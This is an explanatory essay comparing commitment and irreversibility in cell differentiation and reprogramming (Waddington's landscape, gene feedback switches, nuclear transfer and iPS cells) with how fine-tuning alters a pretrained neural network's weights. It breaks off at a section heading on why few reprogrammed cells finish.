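# Commitment and irreversibility in cell reprogramming and in retraining pretrained networks

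## Cell differentiation, network training and what "irreversible" means

In cell differentiation, an unspecialised cell of the embryo becomes a particular type of cell, such as skin, blood or nerve. The earliest cells are pluripotent, meaning they can give rise to every cell type in the body. Their descendants lose this ability step by step and do not ordinarily regain it. A skin cell goes on producing skin cells long after the embryonic signals that made it one have faded. Biologists long regarded differentiation as one-way, but they have since found that adding a few factors, usually proteins that switch other genes on, can turn a specialised cell back into a pluripotent one, which they call reprogramming.

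Artificial neural networks can also reach states that are hard to leave. A network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training gradually adjusts them until the function gives good outputs. Some events early in training have effects that much longer training afterwards does not remove. Developers of language models do most of the training first, on broad data, and then use a shorter stage to train the model to follow instructions, match preferences and behave safely, so it matters how far the shorter stage can change the results of the long one.

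Cell biologists and machine learning researchers both speak of commitment and irreversibility, and both picture differentiation or training as a descent through a landscape. The processes themselves are less alike than these pictures.

### Waddington's landscape

The biological picture comes from the British embryologist Conrad Hal Waddington. In *The strategy of the genes* (1957), he drew a ball at the top of a tilted surface, with valleys that fork repeatedly on the way down and ridges between them. The ball represents a cell, each fork a choice between developmental paths, and the valley ends the finished cell types. If a push sends the ball part of the way up a slope, it rolls back. Waddington called this return to the usual course after a disturbance canalisation. *Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell fate dynamics* explains that the steep hillsides in the drawing represent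 canalisation.

Allen (2015), in *Compelled by the Diagram*, traces Waddington's landscape to a photograph of a railway yard, where wagons go over an incline called the Hump, run downhill and pass through points that sort them into sidings. The comparison left unclear what corresponds to gravity in an embryo and what sets the points, and Allen finds that Waddington's successive images contradict one another. Waddington also imagined the landscape as the roof of a tent. As *Transcription clusters and developmental pathways* describes it, ropes run from the roof to pegs in the ground, the pegs mostly represent genes, and the tension in the ropes sets the shape of the surface.

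Nobody had measured this surface. Waddington wrote that the landscape "cannot be interpreted rigorously" (quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, 2012), but he recommended it to people who, like him, found some comfort in a mental picture, however vague.

His caution has a mathematical reason. Take two genes with activity levels x and y, and let f(x, y) and g(x, y) be the rates at which those levels change. The cell moves straight down the slope of some surface V only if f = −∂V/∂x and g = −∂V/∂y, and such a V can exist only if ∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x. This means a small change in y must alter the rate of x by exactly as much as a small change in x alters the rate of y. Genes need not meet this condition, and Bhattacharya, Zhang and Andersen (2011), in *A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification*, point out that an arbitrary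 pair will not.

They built a substitute landscape for a model of two genes that inhibit each other. Along every path the model can take, they lowered the height by (f² + g²)Δt in each short interval Δt, so that all paths run downhill by construction. They then joined neighbouring paths into one continuous surface. When they simulated 1,000 cells with random fluctuations, fewer cells escaped from a valley as the ridges around it grew higher, so the surface has some predictive value, at least for a model with two genes. Nicol-Benoit, le Goff and Michel (2013), in *Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics*, doubt that anyone can do the same for a whole cell, because the necessary constants are almost impossible to determine. They value landscapes as an aid to thought but write that they "are not realistic modeling tools". *Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated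 intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation* (2025) makes the more radical proposal of dropping the surface and working directly with the rates of change, arguing that noise makes true landscapes much less general than they seem.

In *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models*, Fontaine, Delás and colleagues (2026) fitted a landscape to gene-activity readings from about 40,000 cells, taken at ten time points as mouse stem cells developed into precursor cells of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The landscape predicted the mix of cell types under signalling schedules not used in the fitting. They define a basin as the set of states from which a cell ends up in the same stable state, and say a cell commits when it crosses the boundary of a basin. They note that relatively few systems have been modelled this way, and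 according to *The intrinsic dimension of gene expression during cell differentiation*, the extent to which large-scale data support Waddington's picture is still to be tested.

### Training as descent on a loss landscape

For a neural network, the surface is defined by the loss, a measure the developer chooses of how badly the network does on the training data. The loss landscape plots this measure as a height over all possible settings of the weights. The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. Each step calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where w is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope in every direction, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. Each step normally uses a small random sample of the data, so the descent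 is noisy. Nobody can draw a landscape over billions of weights, but anyone who has the network and the data can compute its height at a given point.

A language model is first pretrained, a long stage in which gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next word or word fragment well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on narrower data. Post-training is the developer's own fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions, match people's preferences and refuse harmful requests. Part of post-training rewards good outputs instead of supplying them, but it still updates the weights using gradients.

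A network with a single weight can illustrate the switch from pretraining to fine-tuning. Suppose the pretraining loss is (w − 3)², the weight starts at w = 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The initial slope is −6, so the first step moves the weight to 0.6. The second moves it to 1.08, and it continues toward 3. Fine-tuning then replaces the loss with (w + 1)². At w = 3 the new slope is 8, so the first step moves the weight to 2.2, and it ends up close to −1. During fine-tuning, the pretraining loss rises from about 0 to about 16, although every step in both stages lowers the loss being used at the time.

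### Two differences between cells and networks

A specialised cell keeps its whole genome. There are exceptions, such as the mature red blood cells of mammals, which have no nucleus at all, but as a rule the cell types of one body contain the same DNA, and Nicol-Benoit and colleagues describe a cell type as one of several stable patterns of activity that the same genes can sustain. The instructions for every other type are therefore still in the nucleus, and reprogramming has to change which of them the cell uses. A network has no such second store. Its weights are at once the record of past training and the machinery that produces the output, and each step of gradient descent writes over them. (How much of an earlier ability survives in the altered weights is an empirical matter, and it varies from case to case.)

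Engineers can get around this by saving a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Loading it exactly undoes all later training with very little computation, but also discards anything useful the network learned in that time. The nearest equivalent in a biology laboratory is a frozen vial of sister cells, which can replace the changed cell but not restore it. So a claim that some effect of training is irreversible has to be about what further training can achieve from the present weights, not about whether anyone could reload an old checkpoint.

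Reprogramming and fine-tuning also differ in direction. In Waddington's picture, reprogramming moves the ball back up the hill, and Nicol-Benoit and colleagues describe it as a jump from a low basin to a higher one. Fine-tuning replaces the training objective, which reshapes the surface, so the network again moves downhill. The contrast is somewhat less sharp because biologists can reshape the surface too. When Bhattacharya and colleagues raised the baseline activity of one gene in their model, the valley of the matching cell type sank relative to its neighbour, and cells rolled into it.

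The remaining difference between cells and networks is whether the old landscape still affects them. Once the forcing stops, a cell's own genes shape its landscape again. The pretraining loss has no effect during fine-tuning unless the developer mixes in old data or penalises movement away from the old weights. If much of what the network learned in pretraining survives, that is because the descent started from the pretrained weights and either was short or found nearby weights that satisfied the new objective and left most of the rest unchanged.

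### Three questions for every case

"Irreversible" is a claim about attempts, and it has little content until one knows who tried what, and for how long. Three questions sort the cases:

1. Does the effect stay when its cause has gone?
2. Does ordinary further development or training undo it?
3. Which stronger intervention undoes it, at what cost and with what residue?

A second toy loss, (w² − 1)², shows why all three are necessary. It has two valleys, at w = −1 and w = +1, with a ridge at 0. A period of unusual training data might temporarily add a term such as 2w to the loss. This removes the right-hand valley, so gradient descent in small steps moves a weight that starts at +1 to about −1.19. When the term is removed, the weight settles at −1 and stays there. This is hysteresis, the dependence of a system's present state on its history, and feedback between genes can produce it in living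 cells.

If the tilt had ended before the weight passed 0, the weight would have rolled back to +1, so 0 is the point of commitment. Real cells show a similar dependence on dose and duration. Fontaine and colleagues found that the level and timing of the signalling protein Sonic Hedgehog determined whether the loss of a cell state was reversible.

More training on the original loss leaves the weight at −1, however long it lasts, because the slope there is zero. An opposite tilt of −2w, applied for long enough, brings it back. A tilt of −w never does, because the left-hand valley disappears only when the coefficient exceeds about 1.54. An experimenter who had tried only tilts no stronger than −w would report that the change was irreversible, which would be true for those tilts but not in general.

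Cells and large networks leave a residue, unlike the toy model, whose single weight cannot store one. A skin cell's specialisation passes the first two tests of permanence but fails the third, because adding a few factors can reverse it, though the success rate is low and chemical marks of the former cell type sometimes remain on the DNA. To detect a residue, an experimenter needs a control that never underwent the change. For reprogrammed cells, this is usually an embryonic stem cell. For a network, it is a run from fresh random weights with the same amount of data and computation.

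### The Hopfield-network model

Most comparisons between embryos and networks are loose. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), for example, charts a language model's training with UMAP, which reduces many measurements to a flat map, and labels the resulting shape with the axes of an animal body. The shape's development looks much the same across runs with different random starts. Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) went further in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*. They also used UMAP, but warned that it is unreliable for quantitative work and derived part of the behaviour by calculation.

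A Hopfield network stores patterns as low points of an energy surface, so a noisy input moves towards the nearest stored pattern. Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield generalized it by adding an exponent, n, that makes the surface steeper. Boukacem and colleagues trained a generalized network with 100 memories to recognise handwritten digits, using 200 images, 20 of each digit. The network multiplies each memory with the input image pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides the sum by a temperature T. It then sets negative values to zero, raises the results to the power n and combines them into a score for each digit. Each memory has 784 entries, one per pixel, so one can view it as an image and watch it change during training.

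With n = 3, the memories drift apart more or less all at once and end as blends of many digits. With n = 30, the process resembles Waddington's drawing. All the memories first come to look like a 1. By about the 900th pass through the data, they look like a mixture of 1 and 9. This mixture is a saddle, a point where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others, and the group divides there. Some memories return to 1s, while the rest move on to a mixture of 4, 7 and 9 and divide again. The memories that end as 3s and those that end as 5s are identical until about pass 1,800. The digits emerge in a largely reproducible order, with 1, 4 and 9 early and 0 and 2 last.

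Boukacem and colleagues also tested commitment using only the digits 1, 7 and 9, starting all 100 memories close to a 1 or close to a 7. At a high temperature, with n either low or high, the starting point decided which of the two digits dominated at the end. At intermediate n, every run passed through the same saddle and ended with a balanced mix. In another experiment, with all ten digits present, they raised the temperature, and the digits disappeared from the final set in roughly the reverse of the order in which they had appeared, until only 1s remained. The memories had stayed at the saddles where they would otherwise have divided. They compare this to intermediate stem cells, which biologists can maintain in culture indefinitely with the right signalling molecules.

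The network is small, the task is easy, and the orderly splitting occurs only in part of the range of n and T. The paper leaves open whether saddles would divide in the same way in transformers, the design behind current language models. The main text reports no run that changed the objective after the memories had specialised, or that tried to return specialised memories to their earlier state. The results depend on the starting point, as one would expect in a system with hysteresis, but the experiments did not test for hysteresis.

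Boukacem, Mani and Francois (2026) do find a reversal in the sequel, *Sandscapes*. They replaced the earlier model, which they found too cumbersome to analyse in full, with a simpler one in which units move towards fixed target states and each target loses its pull as more units occupy it. With 500 units and three targets, the units specialised in two successive splits. When the researchers then removed all the units at two of the targets, the valley under the remaining units disappeared, and these units returned to the middle and specialised again in the same sequence. Their settled state had depended on the other units staying in place. This follows from the rule about crowded targets, which the researchers took from cases such as blood formation, where a shortage of one cell type redirects development towards it. They tested the model on handwritten digits and on data from mouse blood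 cells, but not on a language model.

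## How feedback between genes locks in a cell's fate

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into RNA and use to make a protein, and some of these proteins switch genes on or off. When a protein helps switch on its own gene, a brief signal can start production that then sustains itself. Biologists call this positive feedback, and it is the simplest explanation of how a cell can stay specialised after the signal that made it specialise has gone.

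The fruit fly gene Sxl, which directs female development, shows this feedback in a living animal. According to *Auto-regulatory feedback by RNA-binding proteins*, both sexes copy the gene into RNA, but males keep an RNA segment containing a premature stop signal, so their cells make no fully working protein. In females, a mechanism that counts X chromosomes supplies a small early dose of Sxl protein. Later in development, this protein binds to the RNA of its own gene and makes the cell leave the segment out, which yields more Sxl protein and keeps the loop going.

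Two genes that repress each other can also lock in a cell's fate, because each one keeps itself active by repressing its own repressor. *Network switches and their role in circadian clocks* (2024) classes such pairs as positive feedback and lists feedback loops through the proteins MyoD and GATA-3 among those that control differentiation. The genes that keep a stem cell pluripotent may form a switch too. *Monomeric Bistability and the Role of Autoloops in Gene Regulation* describes the proteins OCT4, SOX2 and NANOG as keeping one another's production either on or off.

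### A one-gene switch worked through

Let x be the amount of a protein that promotes its own production, and suppose it changes at the rate

dx/dt = s + bx²/(1 + x²) − x.

The first term, s, is production driven by an outside signal. The second is production driven by the protein itself. It is close to zero while the protein is scarce and levels off at b when the protein is plentiful. The protein level is squared because many gene-switching proteins work only in pairs. The last term is removal, and the unit of time is the average lifetime of a protein molecule.

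When b = 3 and there is no signal, production and removal balance at x = 0 and wherever 3x = 1 + x², which gives x ≈ 0.38 and x ≈ 2.62. At x = 0.3, the production rate is about 0.25 and the removal rate is 0.3, so the protein level falls to 0. At x = 0.5, production is 0.6 and removal is 0.5, so the level rises to 2.62. The states at 0 and 2.62 are therefore stable, and the unstable state at 0.38 separates them. A system with two stable states under the same conditions is bistable.

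As the signal s rises, the low state moves up and the dividing point moves down until they meet at x ≈ 0.18, when s reaches about 0.086. Above that value only the high state exists. With s = 0.1 the protein level climbs to about 2.75, and when the signal stops it settles at 2.62. The high state would disappear only if s fell below about −0.59. A cell cannot produce protein at a negative rate, so no change in the signal can bring it back to the low state.

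The signal also has to last long enough. If it stops before x passes 0.38, the protein level falls back to 0, so 0.38 is the point of commitment. At s = 0.1 the protein needs about 13 lifetimes to get there, because production barely exceeds removal around x = 0.18. At s = 0.5 it needs less than one lifetime. This kind of slow passage also occurs in whole organisms. *Time-dependent bistability leads to critical slowing down during floral transition in Arabidopsis* (2026) uses it to explain a slowdown when thale cress, a small model plant, switches from growing leaves to flowering.

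Removing the signal s leaves the cell in its high state, but weakening the feedback strength b can switch it off. Without a signal, the steady states above zero are the solutions of x² − bx + 1 = 0, which exist only if b is at least 2. If b drops below that value, the high state disappears and x falls to 0, where it stays even after b returns to 3. Nicol-Benoit and colleagues found in their own one-gene model that temporarily degrading the protein also flips the cell into its low state, where it stays once the degradation stops. In the equation above, with b at 3, removal has to speed up by more than half for the high state to disappear.

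With weaker feedback, for b between 8/(3√3) (about 1.54) and 2, the switch still shows hysteresis but no longer stays on without a signal.

| Feedback b | Low state disappears when s rises above | High state disappears when s falls below | After the signal ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | no jump: one state at every s | no jump: one state at every s | level sinks smoothly to 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.154 | 0.094 | level drops to 0 |
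| 3 | 0.086 | no possible signal | level stays at 2.62 |

With b = 1.8 and s = 0.12, the protein level can be about 0.17 or about 1.13, depending on whether the signal s was lower or higher before. This dependence on history is hysteresis, but the cell still resets as soon as s returns to 0. A biologist who finds a threshold for switching on and a lower one for switching off has therefore not yet shown that the change is irreversible, which requires the lower threshold to be below zero signal.

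The square in the equation matters as much as the feedback loop. If the protein acted singly, the middle term would be bx/(1 + x), and with b = 3 and no signal the state at 0 would be unstable, so any trace of protein would grow until the level reached 2. A usable switch needs feedback to maintain the high state and a steep response to keep small fluctuations from pushing the cell out of the low state.

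### Frog eggs with and without the loop

Ferrell and his co-workers studied such a switch in the immature eggs, or oocytes, of the frog *Xenopus*. An oocyte pauses before completing its divisions and can remain paused indefinitely. The hormone progesterone makes it mature by causing it to produce a protein called Mos, which acts through an intermediate enzyme to switch on another enzyme, p42 MAPK. This leads to the activation of Cdc2, the enzyme that drives the cell into division. Active MAPK also stimulates the production of more Mos, which creates a positive feedback loop.

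Swain Lab's teaching slides, *Positive feedback and bistability in MAP kinase pathways generates memory*, reprint measurements that Ferrell and Machleder published in 1998. In pooled oocytes, MAPK activation rose smoothly with the dose of progesterone because a growing share of the cells had switched completely. Ferrell and Machleder tested 190 treated and 19 untreated oocytes individually, and every one had either more than 90% or less than 10% of the maximum amount of activated MAPK. When they injected Mos into oocytes that a drug had prevented from making new protein, many cells stopped at intermediate levels. The drug had broken the feedback loop by preventing the cells from making more Mos.

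That experiment explained why the switch is sharp but not why it is permanent. An oocyte kept in progesterone for a few hours stays mature for many hours after the experimenter washes the hormone away. Yet the activation of MAPK and Cdc2 depends largely on phosphate groups that enzymes attach and remove, rather than on a permanent step such as the destruction of a protein that held maturation back. Half of the phosphate groups on active MAPK come off within a few minutes.

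In 2003 Wen Xiong and Ferrell tested whether the loop alone held the mature state. They blocked the feedback between MAPK and Mos in three different ways, which corresponds to lowering b in the one-gene equation. A transient stimulus left MAPK and Cdc2 active long afterwards when the loop was intact, but when it was blocked, both enzymes became active and then inactive again, so the oocyte lost its memory of the stimulus. The experiments tracked the key biochemical signs of maturity, so they don't show that a mature egg with a blocked loop becomes immature in every respect.

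A model that Ferrell and colleagues published in 2009 shows how strong the loop has to be. They set Mos production at 0.2 times the progesterone level plus 40M⁵/(20⁵ + M⁵) and Mos removal at M, where M is the Mos concentration. Without progesterone, the model has stable states at 0 and about 38.6 nanomolar, with a dividing point at 20. If the feedback strength were below about 33 instead of 40, the upper state would not exist without the hormone. They took the fifth power and the 20 from measurements on oocyte extracts but chose the 40 themselves. The model therefore shows that a loop of this kind can hold an oocyte in the mature state, but the evidence that this happens comes from the blocking experiments.

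Two things limit how far the oocyte case extends. An oocyte can mature without copying any gene into RNA, and parts of the process continue even after the nucleus is removed, so this memory does not depend on which genes are on. Researchers also disagree about whether progesterone needs the Mos and MAPK branch at all to cause maturation. Xiong and Ferrell showed that removing a feedback loop eliminated the memory, and an experiment in yeast also supports the link between feedback and memory. *Positive-feedback loops as a flexible biological module* (2007) reports that after positive feedback was added to the pathway yeast cells use to respond to a mating signal, a brief high dose of the signal left the pathway persistently active.

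### A valley that disappears

Waddington drew commitment as a valley that divides, with the ball entering one branch. *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape* (Ferrell, 2012) argues that a signal which induces a new fate instead eliminates the valley the cell is in. The one-gene equation shows how. A system with a single variable always has a true landscape, whose height is minus the integral of the variable's rate of change. With b = 3 and no signal, that landscape already has two valleys, one at low gene expression and one at high. The ridge between them stands only 0.02 above the low-expression valley and 0.83 above the high-expression one. As the signal rises, the low-expression valley becomes shallower, and at s ≈ 0.086 it merges with the ridge and disappears, leaving only the high-expression valley.

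This event is a saddle-node bifurcation, where a stable state and an unstable one meet and vanish. In a pitchfork bifurcation, whose simplest equation is dx/dt = μx − x³, a valley instead splits symmetrically in two. When μ is negative, there is one valley, at x = 0. When μ is positive, that point is a ridge between two valleys, at x = √μ and x = −√μ. If μ rises from −1 to 1, the cell ends at 1 or −1 at random. If μ then returns to −1, the valleys merge and the cell goes back to 0.

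Ferrell concludes that Waddington's picture lacks the kind of irreversibility that differentiation has. Its dividing valleys suit events that are reversible in themselves, such as neighbouring cells competing for a fate. Cells in separate valleys stay separate as long as the control parameter μ stays positive, and a defender of the picture can argue that it does, because development does not run its controls backwards. But something has to keep μ positive after the original signal has gone. That mechanism needs a memory of its own, so the explanation again depends on feedback.

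The symmetric split is also a special case. With a small constant bias h, so that dx/dt = h + μx − x³, the cell moves smoothly into the favoured valley as μ rises, and the other valley appears some distance away through a saddle-node bifurcation. Lowering μ far enough still leaves only one valley, and all cells end up in it.

Ferrell's account fits Fontaine and colleagues' definition of commitment as crossing the boundary of a basin. In the worked example, the signal temporarily removes the old valley, and the cell has committed if it is past 0.38 when that valley returns.

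### Chromatin as a slower lock

Cells also have a slower feedback mechanism than the protein loops described so far. In the nucleus, DNA winds around proteins called histones to form chromatin. Enzymes attach small chemical groups to the histones and, in DNA methylation, to the DNA itself. Some of these marks help pack a gene away, making it harder for the proteins that would switch it on to reach it, while others keep it accessible. Active genes tend to gain marks that keep them accessible, and silent genes tend to gain marks that keep them packed away, so each gene has a second positive feedback loop.

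Plugers and Kaneko (2025), in *Evolution of robust cell differentiation mechanisms under epigenetic feedback*, modelled both speeds at once. Each of their 40 genes has an activity x, which runs from −1 (off) to 1 (on), and a modification level θ. Leaving out the random noise they add, the rules are

dx/dt = F(I + c + θ) − x and dθ/dt = ν(x − θ).

Here I is the combined influence of the genes that act on this one, c is a constant, and F is a steep step function that gives 1 when its argument is positive and −1 when it is negative. Activity responds within about one unit of time, but the modification level takes about 1,700 units to follow because ν = 0.0006.

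A gene with c = 0 shows how the slow variable locks the fast one. If its modification level θ is still 0, the gene switches off as soon as I becomes negative. If it has been on for a long time, θ is close to 1 and the gene switches off only when I falls below −1. Suppose other genes then push I down to −1.2. The gene switches off within a time unit or so, but θ, which now sinks from 1 towards −1, takes about 1,155 units to pass zero. If I returns to 0 before then, the gene comes back on, but if I returns to 0 later, the gene stays off.

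Plugers and Kaneko started 64 simulated cells from identical states and, over as many as 2,000 generations, selected the gene networks that produced the most cell types. They defined a type by which of four genes were on, so 16 types were possible, and the selected networks commonly produced more than 12. They did so in three ways. In some networks, gene activity first fluctuated chaotically, and the slow modifications gradually narrowed the fluctuations until each cell settled. In others, cells settled quickly, but their stable state then drifted as noise and modifications pushed them along separate paths. In the rest, cells almost immediately entered stable states that the fast gene circuit already had, so the modifications had little influence on which type each cell became. The researchers consider the first two closest to Waddington's landscape. They acknowledge that their selection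 procedure may not be realistic, and their cells neither receive signals nor influence one another.

Nicol-Benoit and colleagues doubt the common view that chromatin is the cell's long-term memory. They argue that enzymes can remove its marks even from tightly packed chromatin, that histone marks are as reversible as the phosphate groups in the frog egg, and that circuits can hold a state without any marks. The model supports part of this view. In it, a modification level always drifts towards the gene's current activity, so a mark fades once that activity no longer sustains it. The memory lies in the loop between gene and mark. But the mark does make the loop resistant to short pushes, however strong, which a fast circuit is not. The model also uses one number for every kind of mark, although DNA methylation could be more durable because an enzyme copies its pattern onto the new DNA strand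 when a cell divides.

A brief dose of proteins that switch genes on can change the activity of their target genes. But because the lock is slow, reversing differentiation would require continuing the dose until the marks had changed too.

### Different routes out and back

In the one-gene switch, only one protein level varies, so a cell that returns to its earlier state must pass through the same levels in reverse. With more genes, it can return by a different route. In 2011, Jin Wang and colleagues reported that, for a circuit of two genes, the most likely route from the stem cell state to the differentiated state was not the most likely route back. Li and Wang (2013) found the same in a model of 52 genes in *Quantifying Cell Fate Decisions for Differentiation and Reprogramming of a Human Stem Cell Network*.

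Three of those genes switch in a different order when a cell specialises than when it returns to pluripotency. NANOG is active in pluripotent cells, while GATA6 and CDX2 are active in specialised ones. As the cell specialises, NANOG shuts down first, leaving all three genes low. CDX2 then becomes active, followed by GATA6. On the way back, NANOG becomes active while the other two are still on, so all three are high. GATA6 then shuts down, followed by CDX2. Li and Wang call the paths irreversible, meaning that they do not coincide, although their model cell can travel in both directions.

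If the force on a cell is simply the downhill slope of a surface, and random noise is equally strong in all directions, then for trips of the same duration the cell's most likely route from state A to state B is also its most likely route back, retraced. Under a force F, the most likely path x(t) is the one with the lowest value of ∫|dx/dt − F|² dt, which measures how much the noise must contribute. Multiplying out the squares shows that the integral for a path from A to B, minus the integral for the same path run backwards, equals −4∫F·dx, taken from A to B. When F is the downhill slope of a surface, this difference is 4 × (height of B − height of A). It is the same for every route, so the routes rank in the same order in both directions.

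Gene circuits generally lack such a surface, as Bhattacharya and colleagues pointed out. The force then has a rotating part as well as a downhill part, so ∫F·dx depends on the route. Li and Wang attribute the separate paths to this rotating part, which they call the curl flux. Any surface fitted to such a circuit has some error. *Climbing Escher's stairs* fits one to a switch made of two mutually repressing genes and recovers its two valleys, but leaves an error in some regions that no surface could remove. Plain gradient descent on a fixed loss has no rotating part, because every step follows the slope of the loss.

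The predicted order in which the genes switch rests on several approximations. Li and Wang solved for each gene's probability separately, assumed bell-shaped distributions, and picked parameter values that made the two states about equally stable. To trace the routes, they reduced the network to 22 marker genes, each either on or off. They also found that strengthening the activating links between genes made the stem cell state more stable and the differentiated state less stable, so experimenters could also try adjusting those links.

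Laboratory evidence would be hard to interpret even if it showed the predicted order. Li and Wang computed both routes on a fixed network, but embryonic signals and added proteins alter the network while the cell changes state. If the landscape changes shape between the two trips, a cell can return by a different route without any rotating force. Separating the two explanations would require watching cells cross in both directions under the same conditions, which is difficult because specialised cells seldom return without help.

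## Returning differentiated cells to pluripotency, and the traces they keep

In *The Developmental Capacity of Nuclei taken from Intestinal Epithelium Cells* (1962), John Gurdon tested whether a specialised cell still has the genes for other cell types. He took nuclei from the cells lining the gut of feeding tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus* and injected each one into an egg whose own nucleus he had destroyed with radiation. The donor nuclei carried a visible genetic marker that the eggs lacked, so he could confirm that an embryo descended from the gut nucleus.

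Gurdon obtained 10 normal feeding tadpoles from 726 transfers of gut nuclei (about 1.4%), compared with 100 from 279 transfers of nuclei from early embryos (36%). Robert Briggs and Thomas King, who developed the technique in another species of frog, had interpreted a similar decline as a loss of genes. According to *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith II*, they concluded that development changes the genome irreversibly. But if a single gut nucleus can give rise to every cell type in a tadpole, gut cells do not have to lose genes to specialise.

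Gurdon then asked why most transfers had failed. In 347 cases the egg never divided. When he sliced and stained a sample of eggs soon after injection, he found some with no donor nucleus and others with an unbroken donor cell, so the egg had never acted on the nucleus. Another 175 eggs divided abortively, probably because the nucleus had to divide before it had copied its chromosomes. According to Gurdon's later account, *The cloning of a frog*, a body cell normally takes about six hours to copy its DNA, but a nucleus in an egg has only about one.

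Many other embryos divided only in part or developed abnormally. Gurdon transferred nuclei from 20 of these into fresh eggs, and four of the 20 produced at least one normal feeding tadpole. Since such embryos made up 27% of all transfers, he added a fifth of that 27% to the original figure and concluded that at least 7% of gut nuclei could form a whole tadpole. With only 20 embryos, a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44% would fit the result, which puts the total between roughly 3% and 13%. More rounds of transfer brought no further improvement, so the eggs were not gradually restoring something the nuclei had lost.

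Gurdon had two arguments against the possibility that the few successes came from stray unspecialised cells in the gut. He had seen no such cells in the tissue at that stage. Also, at least 20% of the nuclei, and about 70% of those he considered properly tested, could support an embryo with working muscle and nerve, which was too many for stray cells to account for.

The donors were tadpoles, and older cells proved harder to clone from. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* reports that nobody has yet produced a healthy adult amphibian from the cell of an adult one. In mammals, this was achieved in 1996 with Dolly the sheep, cloned from an adult udder cell. It took until 2013 to derive human embryonic stem cells (pluripotent cells grown from an early embryo) by the same method, according to *Cellular reprogramming for understanding and treating human disease* (Kanherkar, Bhatia-Dey and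 colleagues, 2014).

### From 24 candidate genes to four

An egg contains thousands of proteins, and nuclear transfer does not show which of them reprogram the nucleus. In *Induction of Pluripotent Stem Cells from Mouse Embryonic and Adult Fibroblast Cultures*, Takahashi and Yamanaka (2006) guessed that the genes that keep embryonic stem cells pluripotent might also make other cells pluripotent. They listed 24 candidate genes and used viruses to insert them into mouse fibroblasts, which are connective-tissue cells.

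To find the few converted cells among many unconverted ones, they used mice in which a drug-resistance gene sat inside *Fbx15*, a gene active in embryonic stem cells but not in fibroblasts. When they added the drug, only cells that had switched on this part of the genome survived. No single candidate produced a surviving colony. All 24 together produced 22 colonies, and 5 of the 12 they kept growing looked like embryonic stem cells.

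Next they left out one gene at a time. When any one of ten genes was missing, no colonies appeared within ten days, so those ten seemed to matter. The ten without the others worked better than all 24. Leaving out each of the ten in turn reduced the list to OCT4 (which the paper calls Oct3/4), SOX2, KLF4 and c-MYC. All four are transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and switch genes on or off.

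| Genes added | Drug-resistant colonies | What the cells were like |
|---|---|---|
| All four | about as many as with ten genes | most of the lines tested were pluripotent |
| Without SOX2 | 54 | kept dividing but could not specialise |
| Without c-MYC | 36 | flat, unlike embryonic stem cells |
| Without OCT4 or without KLF4 | 1 small colony each | died out in culture |
| Any two | none | |

Surviving the drug did not guarantee that cells were pluripotent. When Takahashi and Yamanaka injected cells from the 54 colonies made without SOX2 under the skin of mice, the cells formed tumours of only unspecialised cells. Most lines made with all four genes formed tumours containing nerve, cartilage and gut-like tissue, which come from the three basic layers of an embryo. The researchers called the successful cells induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells.

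The recipe also worked on fibroblasts from the tails of adult mice. When the researchers injected iPS cells from one adult-derived line into early embryos, the cells contributed to 2 of 18 embryos examined at about 13 days. None of the 27 pups born in these experiments carried any of the cells, so the first iPS cells fell short of embryonic stem cells. The yield was also very low, with colonies numbering in the tens from a dish that started with 800,000 fibroblasts.

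The screen identified one sufficient set of genes, and other sets also work. NANOG was on the original list and turned out to be unnecessary, but in 2007 James Thomson's group reprogrammed human cells with NANOG, OCT4, SOX2 and LIN28. Neural precursor cells already make three of Yamanaka's four factors and need only the fourth, OCT4, according to Cerneckis, Cai and Shi (2024), in *Induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs)*.

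### What happens during reprogramming

The added factors first have to break up the fibroblast's pattern of gene activity. According to Cerneckis and colleagues, the factors displace from the DNA the proteins that keep fibroblast genes active, and the chromatin around those genes then closes. The cells also change shape, since fibroblasts are loose and mobile while pluripotent cells grow in tight colonies. OCT4 and SOX2 turn down *Snail*, a gene that keeps cells loose, KLF4 turns on the gene for a protein that holds cells together, and c-MYC weakens a signal that favours the fibroblast state.

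Many cells then enter an intermediate stage in which they have lost much of their old identity without becoming pluripotent. The genes they still need lie in tightly packed chromatin. Unlike most transcription factors, OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4 can attach to packed DNA, but they do so inefficiently, which probably explains why the early events depend so much on chance. From this stage, some cells continue towards pluripotency and others become something else. The cells made without SOX2, which divided indefinitely but could not specialise, may have got stuck at a similar point.

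The third step is to switch on the cell's own pluripotency genes. Methyl groups on the DNA help keep these genes silent, and TET enzymes start removing those groups. Honig and Murrell (2025), in *Cell identity and 5-hydroxymethylcytosine*, review experiments on mouse fibroblasts that lacked these enzymes. Deleting TET2 alone cut reprogramming yield by 70%. When all three TET enzymes were missing, the cells stalled at the change of shape and none became pluripotent. Adding TET1 can replace adding OCT4, because TET1 strips the methyl groups from the cell's own *Oct4* gene. Removing the old marks is therefore part of the mechanism, as the slow chromatin lock model predicts.

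Finally, the cell has to stay pluripotent without the added genes. The self-sustaining loop among OCT4, SOX2 and NANOG can maintain the new state, much as the one-gene switch stays on after its signal ends. Takahashi and Yamanaka could not show that their lines could do this. The cells' own *Oct4* and *Sox2* genes were only weakly active, and the researchers thought the lines probably still needed the added copies. They tried to make a line from which they could cut out the copies, but the copies had inserted into several chromosomes, so removing them would have rearranged the genome.

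Researchers later put the four genes under the control of a drug, doxycycline, so that they could turn them off. In 2008 Tobias Brambrink, Rudolf Jaenisch and colleagues found that mouse fibroblasts needed these genes on for at least 12 days to commit to becoming iPS cells. The cells' own *Oct4* and *Nanog* genes came on only late in the process.

### Why so few cells finish
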